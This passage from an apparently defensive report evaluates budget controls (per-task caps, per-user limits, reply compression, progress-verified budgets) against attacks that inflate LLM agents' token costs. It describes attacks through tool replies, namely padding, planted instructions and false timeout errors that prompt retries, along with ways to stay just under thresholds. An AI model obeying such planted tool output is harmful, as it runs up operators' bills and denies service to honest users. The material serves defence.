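A cap on each task limits the damage better than one cap shared by all tasks. The most expensive ordinary session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $0.025, and 51 of the 69 attacked sessions cost more than $0.10. A cap of $0.10 per task would therefore have interrupted none of these ordinary sessions. If 5% of sessions were attacked and each used the full $0.10, $100 would cover about 5,190 ordinary sessions instead of 1,750.

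An attacker can still start many tasks, so the operator also needs a budget for each user. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly limit for individual users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. If each user can spend 50 cents a day, using up a $100 daily budget takes 200 accounts:

accounts needed = total budget ÷ budget per user

Cutting the allowance to ten cents raises the number of accounts an attacker needs to 1,000, but an honest customer could then get only two insurance quotes a day. Per-user budgets fail once an attacker can create accounts for less than the operator spends serving them, and accounts on a public chat may cost almost nothing, as Vercel found with throwaway registrations.

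Acme could reserve part of the total for existing customers. If it set aside $60 of each $100 for customers who had logged in with a policy number, an attacker with thousands of new accounts could use up only the other $40. New customers would lose the service, which is serious for an agent that sells policies, but existing customers would keep it.

Per-user budgets don't help much when the attacker controls a tool, because the attack runs in honest users' sessions and uses up their allowances. The per-task cap still limits the bill, but these users don't get answers until the operator disconnects the tool. Recording costs by tool as well as by user would help the operator identify which tool to disconnect.

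### Keeping, deleting or compressing old replies

The host can also make each call cheaper, so that the agent reaches its limits later. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping old tool replies costs more, but deleting them makes many tasks fail. They also tested having the host replace the replies with a short list of facts. The host made the list by fixed rules, without a model call, so producing it added nothing to the bill and a planted instruction couldn't influence how it was written.

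They ran 12 tasks in two versions on models from two providers. In one version, each new reply repeated the facts found so far, so the agent did not need the earlier replies. In the other, every reply contained a record that the agent needed later.

| Treatment of old replies | Extra cost of keeping them instead, when replies repeated the facts | Tasks completed when old records were needed |
|---|---|---|
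| Keep | Not applicable | At least 10 of 12 on each provider |
| Delete | 22% and 36% | 2 of 12 on each provider |
| Compress | 21% and 30% | 10 of 12 and 11 of 12 |

Compression saved nearly as much as deletion and preserved most of the agent's work, but the tasks suited it unusually well. They involved sums, sorted lists and majority votes over small packets of data, from which a program can easily extract the facts. Picking out the sentences of a repair manual that the model will need three steps later is harder for a program. Acme could use a cheap model to summarise the manual, but it would still pay for that model to read the padding once, and the model might follow an instruction hidden in the text.

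### Replaying recorded attacks

To test the four limits, Zhang and colleagues took the token counts from 41 attacks they had recorded earlier and calculated when each limit would have stopped them. The limits would have stopped all 41 attacks at the strict, middle and relaxed settings, with the growth limit responsible for most of the stops. At the middle setting, an attack would have used about 4% of its tokens on average before being stopped.

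A replay can't test how an attacker would respond to these limits, because the recorded attacks took place without them. A real attacker whose sessions kept ending after one large reply would try smaller replies, and additions of just under 2,000 tokens never break the growth limit at the middle setting.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by constructing seven sequences of token counts with full knowledge of the thresholds. One grew by 9,999 tokens a call, one token below the limit. Others grew slowly, spread the work over several tools or made the model write long outputs. At least one of the four limits stopped each sequence, and none cost more than $0.105. The highest cost slightly exceeded the $0.10 cap because the host counts the cost of a call only after making it.

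These tests were also calculations on fixed sequences, so no attacker could try the defence repeatedly and learn from each failure, and no model could behave differently after a limit took effect. In a separate test with live models, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions before the next call, and the provider rejected the other two for being too large. That shows the controls run in the right place, but the attacks still didn't adapt.

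An attacker who knows the cap can also stay below it. With a cap of $0.10 per session, ten thousand sessions at nine cents each would cost the operator $900 instead of the usual $140. The cap reduces the attack's effect from 59 times the usual cost to about six times, but doesn't stop it.

### Honest work that the limits stop

The growth limit caused few false alarms. At the middle setting, it interrupted two of 1,050 ordinary sessions, or 0.19%. Both started with a very short first call, which made normal growth look large by comparison.

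The step limit was much worse. It stopped all 60 longer workflows, which had eight to twelve steps and were not under attack. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule to allow more steps while the context was growing normally. The new rule stopped none of the 60 and still contained the 41 recorded attacks. But they had designed it using those same 60 workflows, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. The $0.10 cap still stopped seven of the 60.

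In another experiment, an agent received 24 ten-step tasks. With a fixed cap of $0.10, it completed 13. The cap stopped nine others after nine steps each, so the operator paid for nearly all the work and got no answer. Under a second scheme, the host released up to $0.16, but only after checking that the agent had made progress. The agent completed 22 tasks under this scheme.

| | Fixed $0.10 | Up to $0.16 after verified progress |
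|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Average cost per task attempted | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost divided by tasks completed | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The lower cap made each attempt cheaper but each finished task about 50% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a plain cap of $0.16 might have done as well, so the benefit may not have come from checking progress. The experiment does show that an operator should set the cap from the cost of its own longest legitimate tasks. Even with cache discounts, the 20-call task would cost 15 cents on Opus 5.5, so it would fail under a ten-cent cap.

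### How many tools have limits of their own

Zhang and colleagues also looked for limits in public MCP software. They randomly chose 100 of 3,830 projects that contained tool servers or the code that connects them to hosts, and read all the code in the 95 that were still public. They found at least one working safeguard in 17 (17.9%). With a sample of this size, the true share is probably between 11.5% and 26.8%.

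| Type of limit | Projects out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Steps | 9 |
| Rate of use | 7 |
| Input size | 5 |
| Cost | 1 |

Some projects had more than one type, but none had all four. The audit couldn't detect limits that an operator sets outside the code, for example in a cloud provider's control panel.

Tool developers may not be to blame for the low figure, because they don't know how long the conversation is, what the model costs or how much the operator is willing to spend. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python developer kit, they closed the report and replied that the host is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. The reply is reasonable, but operators are exposed if they assume that a popular tool has its own limits.

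### Budgets that depend on verified progress

In *Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026), Chen and colleagues tested the system described earlier, in which the host confirms each step in the company's own records and keeps a reserve for resuming interrupted work. The host also releases the budget for the next step only after confirming the last one. If an airline's agent reports that it has changed a booking, for example, the host first checks that the booking shows the change.

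Each step gets its budget once, and retrying or renaming the step doesn't renew it. Chen and colleagues based the amount on ordinary runs, starting from what the most demanding step needed in 95% of tasks. A tenth of the total goes into the recovery reserve, which the host can use for up to three attempts.

The host also reserves tokens before each call. If Acme's quote agent sends 3,000 input tokens and may write up to 2,048, the host sets aside 5,048. If the call uses only 3,500, the host returns the other 1,548 to the budget. The host blocks any call that could use more tokens than the budget has left, so the total can't overshoot as it did with the $0.10 cap.

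Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer service for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. They compared it with an agent that had the same task plan and tools but none of the new budget controls. Three attacks each ran at four strengths:

- Up to four blocks of 128 kilobytes of useless text entered the agent's context after tool calls.
- One tool reply contained up to 512 kilobytes of padding.
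- Up to four tool calls returned a false timeout error with an instruction to try again.

The table gives average tokens per task at the highest strength, with Qwen3.8-Flash. The share of extra tokens prevented is the number of tokens saved divided by the number the attack added to the unprotected agent's normal use of 179,400.

| Attack | Tokens, unprotected | Tokens, protected | Reduction | Share of extra tokens prevented | Change in task success |
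|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated useless text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% | From 57% to 43% |
| One huge reply | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% | Down 3 points |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% | From 43% to 48% |

The system contained the huge reply almost completely. It saved few tokens against the false errors, partly because that attack added few. Against repeated text, some of the saving probably came from abandoned tasks, since the agent finished fewer tasks with the system than without it. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system cut tokens by about 74% for the huge reply, but at the highest strength of all three attacks, task success was lower with the system than without it.

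Without an attack, the system had little overall effect. On Qwen, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. On DeepSeek, success rose from 83% to 86%. Results varied more by business. On Qwen, success fell from 69% to 64% for the shop and rose from 90% to 100% for the airline, though the airline's rise was a difference of only two tasks out of 20.

When Chen and colleagues removed the recovery reserve, the protected agent's task completion rates under the three attacks, averaged over all strengths, fell from 58%, 64% and 55% to 21%, 23% and 31%. The unprotected agent completed 57% of tasks even at the highest strength of the repeated-text attack, so without a way to resume work, the limits stopped more tasks than that attack did.

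The comparison leaves out a simpler alternative, a single spending cap with no checks on progress, so it doesn't show how much the extra controls add. The attacks followed fixed scripts and didn't adapt to the budgets. The system also requires the operator to describe each task in advance.

### Attacks that stay within the budget

These limits measure tokens, steps and money, so they don't help against an attack that uses little of any of them. An offensive reply, for example, costs Acme about as much as a polite one. The limits also miss false refusals, cryptocurrency mining on the host's own machine and most data theft.

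Compute theft can stay small too. A visitor who gets Acme's agent to write a program costs the company 5.2 cents, well under a ten-cent cap. A thief who used a stolen key to take $1,000 of model access a month would add about 8% to Acme's usual bill, which the company could mistake for growth. The thief could continue for years without reaching a $15,000 cap. Acme would have to detect the theft by checking where the requests came from or what they contained.
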